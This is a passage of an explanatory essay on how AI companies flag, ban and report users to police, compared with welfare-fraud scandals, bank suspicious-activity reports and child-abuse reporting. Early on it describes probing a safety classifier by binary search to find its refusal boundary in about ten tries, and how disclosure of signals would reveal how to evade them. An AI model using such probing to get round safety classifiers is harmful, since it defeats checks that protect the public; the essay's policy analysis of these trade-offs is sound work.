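Telling misusers why they were flagged is more likely to help them evade detection if they can easily change what gave them away. One of Anthropic's biology cases involved a new account with a randomly generated email address. If Anthropic told the user that the address had looked suspicious, he could choose a more ordinary one next time. Welfare agencies risk much less by explaining their decisions. Telling Dana that the software divided her yearly income by 26 wouldn't help a cheat, who can't change the wages an employer reports to the tax office. Telling a Dutch parent which document was missing might help a forger, but honest parents needed that information to claim money they were owed.

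Offenders can also learn a good deal by trial and error. Suppose someone can write 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to plainly dangerous, and a classifier blocks everything beyond a certain point. If he starts in the middle and discards half the remaining range after each answer, he can find the limit in about ten attempts, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. He only needs to see whether each request is refused, even if the company never explains why. Real classifiers don't have such a neat boundary, and a company can ban people who keep testing it, but a group with thousands of fraudulent accounts can continue after losing a few.

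The last premise is the hardest to judge. In the earlier example of 100 million users, a company that acted on its classifier's flags without telling the users would do this to more than 100 innocent people for every dangerous one. That could still be justified if one of the dangerous users was close to building a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for a suspected breach of an age limit.

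The argument is usually put as a choice between secrecy and disclosure, but a company can tell the user some things and withhold others.

| What the company tells the user | How it helps an innocent user | What a dangerous user learns |
|---|---|---|
| That it has blocked, weakened or banned something | She can appeal, or stop relying on a weakened answer | That this attempt failed, which is often obvious anyway |
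| Which rule it applied | She can send relevant evidence, such as Omar's contract with his client | What kind of misuse the company suspects |
| Which messages or activity led to the decision | She can explain the context | Roughly what to avoid next time |
| The exact signals and thresholds | She can show that the method is faulty | How to evade it |

Disclosing the information in the first two rows gives away little, so the secrecy argument rarely justifies withholding it. The argument is much stronger for the last row. There, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a compromise in which a regulator or court can examine a method that the accused can't see. But they have to be able to check what the company says. The Dutch regulator initially received a false answer about nationality, and later demanded documents, questioned staff and looked inside the systems.

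Companies may also be unable to give a precise reason for blocking a request. Like the Dutch risk model, a probe such as Fable 5's produces a score, and its developers may not know which part of a conversation raised that score. They can still tell the user whether the biology check or the cybersecurity check blocked the request.

Even a bare notice can sometimes help a dangerous user. Someone designing a toxin might waste weeks on subtly weakened answers, but if he could see the fallback, he would know at once to try another company's model. This is the strongest argument for Fable 5's original approach, but it applies better to a poisoner than to an AI developer. An outright refusal would also withhold the dangerous help, and it would not give an innocent biologist bad answers that she might trust in the laboratory.

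Telling a user which rule he is accused of breaking can also reveal what the company knows. If he is banned for weapons research but has never mentioned weapons, he can infer that the company has connected him to something outside the conversation. If the company notifies one member of a criminal network before it has found the others, they can delete evidence and move to new accounts.

In these cases the company has a good reason to delay the notice, perhaps until it has closed the related accounts or the police have finished their inquiries. Someone outside the investigation should set a deadline and approve any extension. Without a deadline, secrecy can last for years. The Dutch tax authority ran its fraud list for seven years before the people on it learned from the news that it existed.

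## Can a wrong decision be undone?

Knowing about an accusation isn't enough to get it reversed. Suppose an AI company bans Omar on a Monday, and he has to finish testing a client's server by Friday. The company must tell him promptly, at an address he reads, and someone with the power to reopen his account must look at his evidence. In the meantime, the company should hold back whatever part of the penalty it safely can, and it must not delete his work. If the ban turns out to be wrong, the company should also repair the damage, which might mean refunding his subscription, clearing his record and perhaps compensating him for losing the client.

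The welfare agencies did badly on most of this, and governments have since spent years, and a great deal of money, on repair.

### What it cost to repair the welfare scandals

Michigan started with refunds. In August 2017, two years after it stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was returning more than $20.8 million. Its review had reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, so the refunds averaged roughly $470 per reversed finding, although many of the people accused had presumably paid little or nothing by then.

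A refund doesn't compensate anyone for what happened while the money was gone. Grant Bauserman, Teddy Broe and other claimants had to sue for that, and their class action took almost nine years and reached the state's Supreme Court twice, according to Bridge Michigan. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, which allowed payments to begin, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said all of them would receive more than they had lost.

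Most of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency had reviewed got nothing from the settlement. The lawyers' website for finding eligible people received 9,989 submissions, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*, but only about a third as many people qualified. The State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) that a 2019 decision by the state's Supreme Court had reduced the number who were eligible.

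Australia settled the Robodebt class action twice. In the first settlement, in November 2020, the government agreed to repay the A$751 million it had unlawfully collected and to add A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. The extra money averaged less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid.

The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to challenge the first settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement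 in Australian history. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026 and said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". The government's secrecy had made the debts hard to contest, and it probably made the first settlement smaller too.

Recipients who registered in time can choose a quick fixed payment or an individual assessment. Those who repaid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without providing evidence, and others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. An individual assessment may pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but the claimant has to document the harm. The new settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

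The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration, and A$35 million of the compensation will go to the company that financed the litigation.

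In 2020, the Netherlands decided to compensate the parents harmed by the childcare benefits scandal. It expected several thousand victims but has paid 44,000 people. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them weren't victims, according to *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026). Each received €30,000 or more, so if the sources are right, the state paid at least €600 million to the wrong people.

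The dispute is about whether parents received a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond. The government treated parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending one. Officials warned from the beginning that many of these parents had received the letter. NRC's sources say the responsible politicians feared that the public would accuse them of mistreating the parents again, so they wouldn't let staff check the records. Government auditors concluded earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate. The finance ministry replied that people had widely assumed the records were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe the parents. The ministry said it couldn't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

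The tax authority used to presume against parents and take money from those who couldn't prove their case. Now the state was presuming in parents' favor and paying them without looking at evidence it already held, a mistake far less harmful to parents. A letter also shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, not that the authority was right to stop the benefit. Checking every file might have been worse for the real victims, who were already waiting years. But the 44,000 payments don't show how many families the authority wronged.

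Money couldn't reverse some of the harm. Gerda Deceuninck got into trouble in 2010 after declaring an extra 30 minutes of childcare to make up for an earlier week when she had declared too little. The penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and her two daughters went into care. They still hadn't come home when parliament's second inquiry reported in February 2024, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*. The article says courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some other counts are lower. By then, children had returned home in 23 cases.

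### How often do AI companies reverse their bans?

Anthropic has published its totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year since July 2024. The last two columns here are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
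| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

The overturn rate in the last column covers only bans that users appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans in early 2026, and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Many of the banned accounts may be spam or duplicates. A reseller who loses 500 accounts with false names will probably open 500 more instead of writing to customer support, whereas Omar would appeal the same day. If innocent users are more likely to appeal, the overturn rate exaggerates how often Anthropic is wrong. But many innocent people may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and their bans are never counted as mistakes.

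Anthropic's published totals for early 2026, 11.4 million bans and 42,000 successful appeals, do not show how many bans were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or about 0.4% of bans. If only one in ten of them did, it made 420,000, or 3.7%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. They may reject an appeal from a novelist who can't prove why she asked about poison, or believe a fraudster with a good story. An overturn rate therefore measures how reviewers decided the appeals they received, which is useful but isn't the same as how often the original decisions were wrong.

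Michigan's figures show how large the difference can be. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases. The agency's later review reversed 85% of MiDAS's unappealed fraud findings. The judges' figure isn't limited to MiDAS fraud findings, but anyone who had judged the system by it would have badly underestimated how often it was wrong.

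It is also unclear why Anthropic's overturn rate more than tripled in 2026. The company may have banned more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Bans rose almost eightfold at the same time, and the reasons for them may have changed. Anthropic described bans in the first two periods as penalties for breaking its usage policy, but for the later periods it also listed breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

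Three researchers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, suggest a more modest way to use such numbers. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, treat each successful appeal as the platform's own admission that it was wrong. However few people appeal, the platform must have made at least that many mistakes. In symbols,

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

where F is the number of wrong decisions, R is the number the platform reversed, and ε is the share of reversals that weren't real admissions. A platform might restore an account out of goodwill, for example. If Omar wins because he sends a contract the company had never seen, his case belongs in ε too, since the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

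Suppose a platform removes a million posts and promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. If it later reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%, it has broken the promise. This would be true even if 36% of the reversals were undeserved, because the other 30,080 would still exceed the 30,000 allowed. The paper is theoretical and has no results from a real platform, but the reasoning is simple enough to check by hand.

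The method would suggest that at least 0.4% of the bans in Anthropic's latest figures were wrong, though that minimum would be lower if some reversals weren't real admissions of error. But Agarwal and colleagues require the reversals to come from the same group of decisions as the total, and some appeals that Anthropic decided in early 2026 probably concerned bans from 2025. The method also needs a target that the company has announced in advance. Without one, the 42,000 reversals can't show that Anthropic fell short. The EU's platform transparency rules don't require such a target.

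Outsiders know even less about OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but no overall totals for bans or appeals.

### The day OpenAI suspended the wrong people

On 5 June 2026, some ChatGPT users lost their accounts. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which keeps a copy of the updates, records that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. and admitted the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. By the evening it had restored access but was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, about 17 hours after it started, after emailing affected users about their accounts and subscriptions. OpenAI didn't explain in the updates what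 went wrong or say how many people were affected.

This was far faster than Michigan's nine-year lawsuit. A software mistake that affects many people at once is easy to notice, and a company can reverse it for all of them without hearing each appeal. Robodebt was also a single mistake that affected many people, but for years the Australian government corrected it only for people who complained.

A bulk correction can still miss people. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user reported still being locked out after the company said it had solved the problem. A reply suggested that OpenAI might have processed the user's appeal before the general fix, and that the account probably needed an individual review. (The reply dated the event to 5 July, apparently a mistake for 5 June.) If that explanation is right, someone who appealed promptly could have been worse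 off than someone who waited.

Three weeks later, OpenAI wrongly cancelled some subscriptions and took about ten hours to fix the problem, according to its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). OpenAI didn't describe the cancellations as suspensions.

Other users complain that nobody reads their appeals. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber, cucumberEl, wrote that OpenAI had suspended their account four days after a renewal and answered every appeal with an automated rejection. A support worker replied and followed up on the case. This and similar posts are a good reason to ask OpenAI how it handles appeals, but they don't show how often it rejects people without a proper review, because users whose appeals went smoothly have little reason to post and some of the people complaining may have broken the rules.

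OpenAI commits to little in its *Transparency & content moderation* policy (2026). The company "may notify" users of the reasons for a decision and "may reassess" it if they appeal. It promises to reverse the penalty if an appeal succeeds, but the policy doesn't mention compensation for lost work.

### Meta's disputed bans

Social media companies have been banning people for much longer than AI companies have, and their users' experience is not encouraging. In March 2026 Meta accused Camille Hanson of fraud and deception and flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her it would permanently delete her information and she couldn't ask for another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).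 Permanent deletion is a particularly bad penalty for someone who may be innocent, because no later decision can reverse it.

Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times took up her case. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

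Meta had announced in March that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. It says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman pointed out that Meta's older tools had imposed all five bans the newspaper asked about, so those cases don't show that the new tools are worse.

That is a fair point about the five cases, but the 13% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff were wrong. If they misjudged 100 accounts in every 1,000, the new tools would still misjudge 87, whereas the tools would be very good if the staff misjudged only one. Meta could also make more mistakes overall if it used the tools to make more decisions. With 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 20% more decisions, the total would rise by about 4%. The comparison also doesn't measure how well Meta corrects the mistakes that remain,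 and Hanson's complaint was as much about the appeal as about the original ban.

### The right to complain in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives European users some protection by requiring hosting services, which store what users provide, to explain their restrictions. An explanation must give the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to seek redress, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises.

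Users of online platforms (broadly, hosting services that publish what people post) then have at least six months to complain to the company for free. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the company may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*. A person might not read each complaint, though, because Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording seems to let software handle individual cases while staff supervise the process at a higher level.

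Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through these internal systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). The rate varies widely between companies. In the second half of 2025, the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it resolved and YouTube in 9.6%, according to figures compiled by Maynard in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Reviewing product listings is so different from reviewing videos that the gap is little evidence of which company is more careful.

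A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. In the year to March 2026, the centre examined the disputed content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). That figure includes cases in which users wanted someone else's post taken down. When the platform had removed the user's own content, the centre disagreed 52% of the time.

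In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't hand over the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Maynard calculates that 85.5% of outside bodies' decisions in late 2025 went against the platforms, but if that figure includes defaults, it partly measures how often platforms failed to cooperate.

Account suspensions are the closest parallel to a ban by an AI company, and the system has barely worked for them. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got enough material to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. Most of the other users could get a default decision at best, and because the centre's decisions aren't binding, a user can win and still be suspended. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide a case, which would have been too late for Omar, whose deadline was Friday.

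It is also doubtful how far these rights extend to chatbot users. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such classification of an AI chatbot. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates and undergo independent audits. But the text of the law published by the Council of the European Union treats search engines and online platforms as separate categories, and the right to complain belongs to users of platforms. The designation therefore doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user a right of appeal.

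ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. But many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

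The companies' documents are vague about what is covered. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of customised chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It says users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions. Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law but doesn't specify which in its February 2026 overview.

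The law's wording may leave another gap. According to Prighter's *Statement of reasons* and its text on complaints, the duty to give reasons and the right to complain apply when a company restricts someone because of information that person provided. This could plausibly include a ban for asking Claude to write an exploit, if the law applies to that part of the service. It might not include a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country, because that ban is based on the user's location rather than anything they wrote.

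If Omar lived in the EU, he might have to argue about all this before anyone considered whether he was innocent. He couldn't take his case to Appeals Centre Europe, which handles only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. His best hope would be that the company's own reviewers agreed with him. They could reopen his account and restore his files, but they couldn't take back a report the police had already read.

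## What happens when companies report their users to the police?

Once an AI company reports a user to the police, it no longer controls what happens. Officers may question the user, search their home or arrest them, and the company can't stop any of this by reopening the user's account. That is a good reason to be slow to report people. But in the best-known case so far, OpenAI decided not to report a user who killed eight people eight months later.

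### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

OpenAI had identified and banned her before the attack. Its vice president of global policy described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks afterward (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged her account in June 2025, and human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't refer her to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

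The first two stages therefore worked. The software picked one dangerous person out of hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers correctly found that she had broken the rules, but the sanction chosen was the wrong one.

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated at the time whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations, as Weichel noted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

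OpenAI has also described its threshold in two slightly different ways. O'Leary wrote "credible and imminent", but an earlier company statement quoted by The Standard required a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A believable plan with no date would meet the earlier wording but not O'Leary's. The attack came eight months after the ban, so there may have been nothing imminent to find in June 2025.

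The ban also failed, because the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. Banning her without telling the police may even have made her harder to watch, because she moved from an account that reviewers had examined to one that nobody had connected with her.

By the time O'Leary wrote her letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. It would consider a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and she said the company would report the same account if it discovered it now. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force when the shooting happened, nobody seems to have applied them to people the company had already banned.

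OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Reviewers consider a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They refer a few cases for more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria and, for difficult cases, advice from mental health experts. The company still tells the police only about a risk it considers imminent and credible, but it can now infer such a risk from less explicit evidence.

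It isn't clear that a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". The police would have had eight months to act, but what they could have done depends on what she had written and what Canadian law allowed. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims so that they can go to trial in British Columbia, partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. A California judge has ordered the release of her conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so outsiders may soon be able to assess the June decision better.

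Even then, when they read those conversations, they will know about the shooting, and the reviewers didn't. Suppose OpenAI banned 500 other people that summer for equally disturbing messages, and none of them hurt anyone. The shooter's conversations would look just as alarming, but a rule that reported the shooter to the police would also have sent the police to those 500 people. OpenAI hasn't published the real number.

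### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

OpenAI gave almost no evidence for this. Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much effect the looser criteria had. The effect would be large if the company made 20 referrals in the same months of 2025, but small if it made 180.

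Governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. The company volunteered information about users more often than that in the following three months. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to demand someone's private messages, so a judge considers the evidence first, but when a company volunteers them, its own staff make that decision.

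OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing outcomes. The most useful figure would be the number of referrals in which the police found no danger. That figure would still be hard to interpret, because officers who find no danger may have met an innocent person or arrived early enough to change someone's mind. Arrests aren't a much better measure of accuracy, since the police may arrest someone mainly because a company said he was dangerous.

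The October post also announced milder measures. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. These measures give reviewers options besides banning a worrying user or calling the police, but they depend on the same difficult judgment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't define the warning signs and said it was still working out how to recognise them reliably.

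### What happened to the people they reported

OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of successful referrals. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy.

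His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked the context for his messages. "Then I'd wait for him behind the barn" would read as fiction if ChatGPT had asked what happens next in a thriller, but as a threat if it had asked how the user was feeling about his son. A child's life may have been at stake, so it was reasonable to act quickly. But including the replies would have taken OpenAI little effort, and if the man is innocent, he cannot get the 54 days back.

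The other story was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Rijo mentions it only briefly, and a cyberstalking charge alone doesn't show that the referral stopped a violent plot.

A Florida prosecution began with a report from Anthropic. A woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee reviewed it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

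That word matters because Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them. Someone who writes a violent fantasy in a notebook and keeps it in a drawer hasn't sent it to anyone, but if she types it into a chatbot, she has sent it to a company whose staff may read it, even if she thinks of it as private. A court could therefore treat the company's monitoring as part of what turned her diary into a threat.

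The charge also limits what we can learn from the case about Anthropic's judgment. Prosecutors don't have to prove that she would have attacked anyone, only that she made the threat. A conviction would show that Anthropic had correctly reported a crime, but not that it had prevented a shooting.

### Reports of child abuse images

Technology companies have much more experience reporting child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. One user or one image can lead to several reports, so the totals don't show the number of offenders. The increase could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection.

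OpenAI's totals don't separate known images found by hash matching from new images flagged by classifiers. Anthropic's totals do, and most of its reports come from hash matching. In early 2026, another 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking or an immediate danger to a child, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

Hash matching and classifiers fail in different ways. A hash match means someone has already looked at that picture and classified it as abuse. The match can still mislead if that person made a mistake, or if the user was passing on the image to condemn it. A classifier instead has to infer what the picture shows, and a photograph of a naked child may look much the same whether a parent took it for a doctor or an abuser took it to share.

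This happened in February 2021 to a father in San Francisco, whom Kashmir Hill called Mark in her New York Times report the following year. His toddler had a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. Mark's Android phone copied the pictures to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Google closed Mark's account two days after the family took the photographs. Its classifier had flagged a picture, and Google's process included a human check before it reported him. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal. He lost years of email and family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

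The San Francisco police obtained warrants and searched everything Google held about Mark. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't reach Mark because Google had disabled his email and phone. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, when the police mailed him a letter. He sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore his account.

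Google's human reviewer, classifier and appeal process all failed to correct the mistake. The police did better because they gathered the context before deciding. But they could only close their own case, and no one could make Google accept the result. A user cleared after a report from an AI company could easily be in the same position.

Police statistics suggest that many reports don't involve a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that about 48% weren't relevant under German criminal law. Switzerland's federal police once said that around 80% of the machine-generated reports it received had no criminal relevance.

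"Not relevant" doesn't always mean that the company was wrong, because a picture might break an American company's rules but be legal in Germany. Irish figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained from the police, show the difference more clearly. Of 4,192 reports from NCMEC, the police confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and found that 471 (11%) were not. The other 2,869 shouldn't be counted in either group. The Council also found that the police had kept information about people they had already cleared.

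These figures cover reports from all kinds of online services, mostly from before AI companies reported in large numbers. They don't separate hash matches from classifier predictions, so we can't use them to measure the accuracy of either method. They are better evidence of how a high volume of reports affects the people who receive them. In a 2024 study of the American system, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that officers struggled to work out which reports might lead them to a child in danger, partly because companies often left out important details. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for standards that would make reports more useful and reduce investigators' workload.

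### What banks report

Banks have been reporting suspicious customers for even longer. American banks and other financial firms must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network about transactions that may involve crime. They filed about 4.6 million of these suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

The reports come from a process much like the policing of AI misuse. Software flags unusual transactions, staff review the alerts, and the bank reports some of them. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks that in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. Europol estimated in 2017 that EU authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received further.

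The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful. A report can also be useful even if nobody calls the bank about it, because investigators search the reports years later, when they already have a suspect. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But a report about a suspicious payment stays useful much longer than a report that someone may attack a school next week.

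A bank isn't allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them. In the United States this ban on "tipping off" covers the report and anything that would reveal it, and in Britain a banker who breaks a similar rule can go to prison. The purpose is sensible, since a money launderer who knew about the report could move the money. But an innocent customer can't explain a transaction if she doesn't know that anyone has questioned it.

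In 2023, Ron Lieber and Tara Siegel Bernard described in The New York Times how banks were closing customers' accounts with little warning and no real explanation. A bank that has filed several reports about someone may decide that keeping them as a customer isn't worth the risk. Suppose a market trader deposits a lot of cash every Monday. The bank's software flags the deposits and the bank reports them. After the third report, the bank closes her account, and she may find out only that it is gone. The reports have led to a punishment even though the authorities never looked at them to establish whether she had done anything wrong.

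AI companies could copy this by accident. If a company bans every user it refers to the police and can't explain the referral, those users lose their accounts whether or not the police find anything. OpenAI says it reviews appeals against its bans, but a reviewer who knows about an unresolved police referral may be reluctant to restore the account.

### Why punishing silence produces more reports

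Banks report so much partly because the law punishes them for reporting too little but hardly ever for reporting too much. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to breaking American money-laundering laws and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, partly because it had failed to report suspicious transactions. A bank that reports an innocent customer is broadly protected from lawsuits over it.

The rules on child abuse material also favour reporting. A large online service that knowingly fails to report it can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law shields services from most claims over reports they shouldn't have made, which is one reason someone like Mark would struggle to hold Google responsible.

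The effect is easy to see in a small calculation. Let q be the chance that a user is dangerous, L the cost to the company if it says nothing and the user attacks someone, W the cost to the company of reporting an innocent person, and k the cost of preparing a report. A company that cares only about money will report the user when

q × L > k + (1 − q) × W

Suppose failing to report a user before an attack would cost a company $10 million in damages, a report costs $500 to prepare, and a wrong report costs the company nothing else. On financial grounds, the company should report anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous. If each wrong report also cost it $10,000, the cut-off would rise to about 1 in 950. That is still very low, but the company would no longer gain by reporting people whose risk lay between those two figures. In either case, the person it reports may suffer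 far more than $10,000 of harm, which the company doesn't pay for.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, shows how high fines for failing to report can defeat the purpose of reporting. In the paper's model of money laundering, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, so its decision to report someone conveys useful information. If the fines are too high, the bank reports everyone, and its reports no longer help the government tell who is suspicious. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. It would be strange to charge a company for trying to stop a shooting, but the government could get some of the same benefit by publishing how often each company's referrals turn out to be useful.

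OpenAI now faces strong pressure to report users to the police. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's lawsuit is in addition to these. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A wrongly reported user would probably have a much weaker claim, since the company could reply that the police themselves decided to arrest him.

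There is little sign so far that companies are overwhelming the police with referrals. Two hundred in three months is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it may be too few. Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back, because people won't confide in a chatbot that they expect to call the police. Some of those people will be frightened by their own violent thoughts and looking for someone to talk them down. If they stop confiding, the company loses both the chance to direct them to help and the warning that they might become violent.

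## Where does the comparison with AI misuse break down?

Missing a threat when policing AI misuse can do far more harm than missing a case in welfare enforcement, as Tumbler Ridge showed. So someone could agree that Robodebt and MiDAS were disgraceful and still doubt that they are much of a guide here.

### Do higher stakes justify more false accusations?

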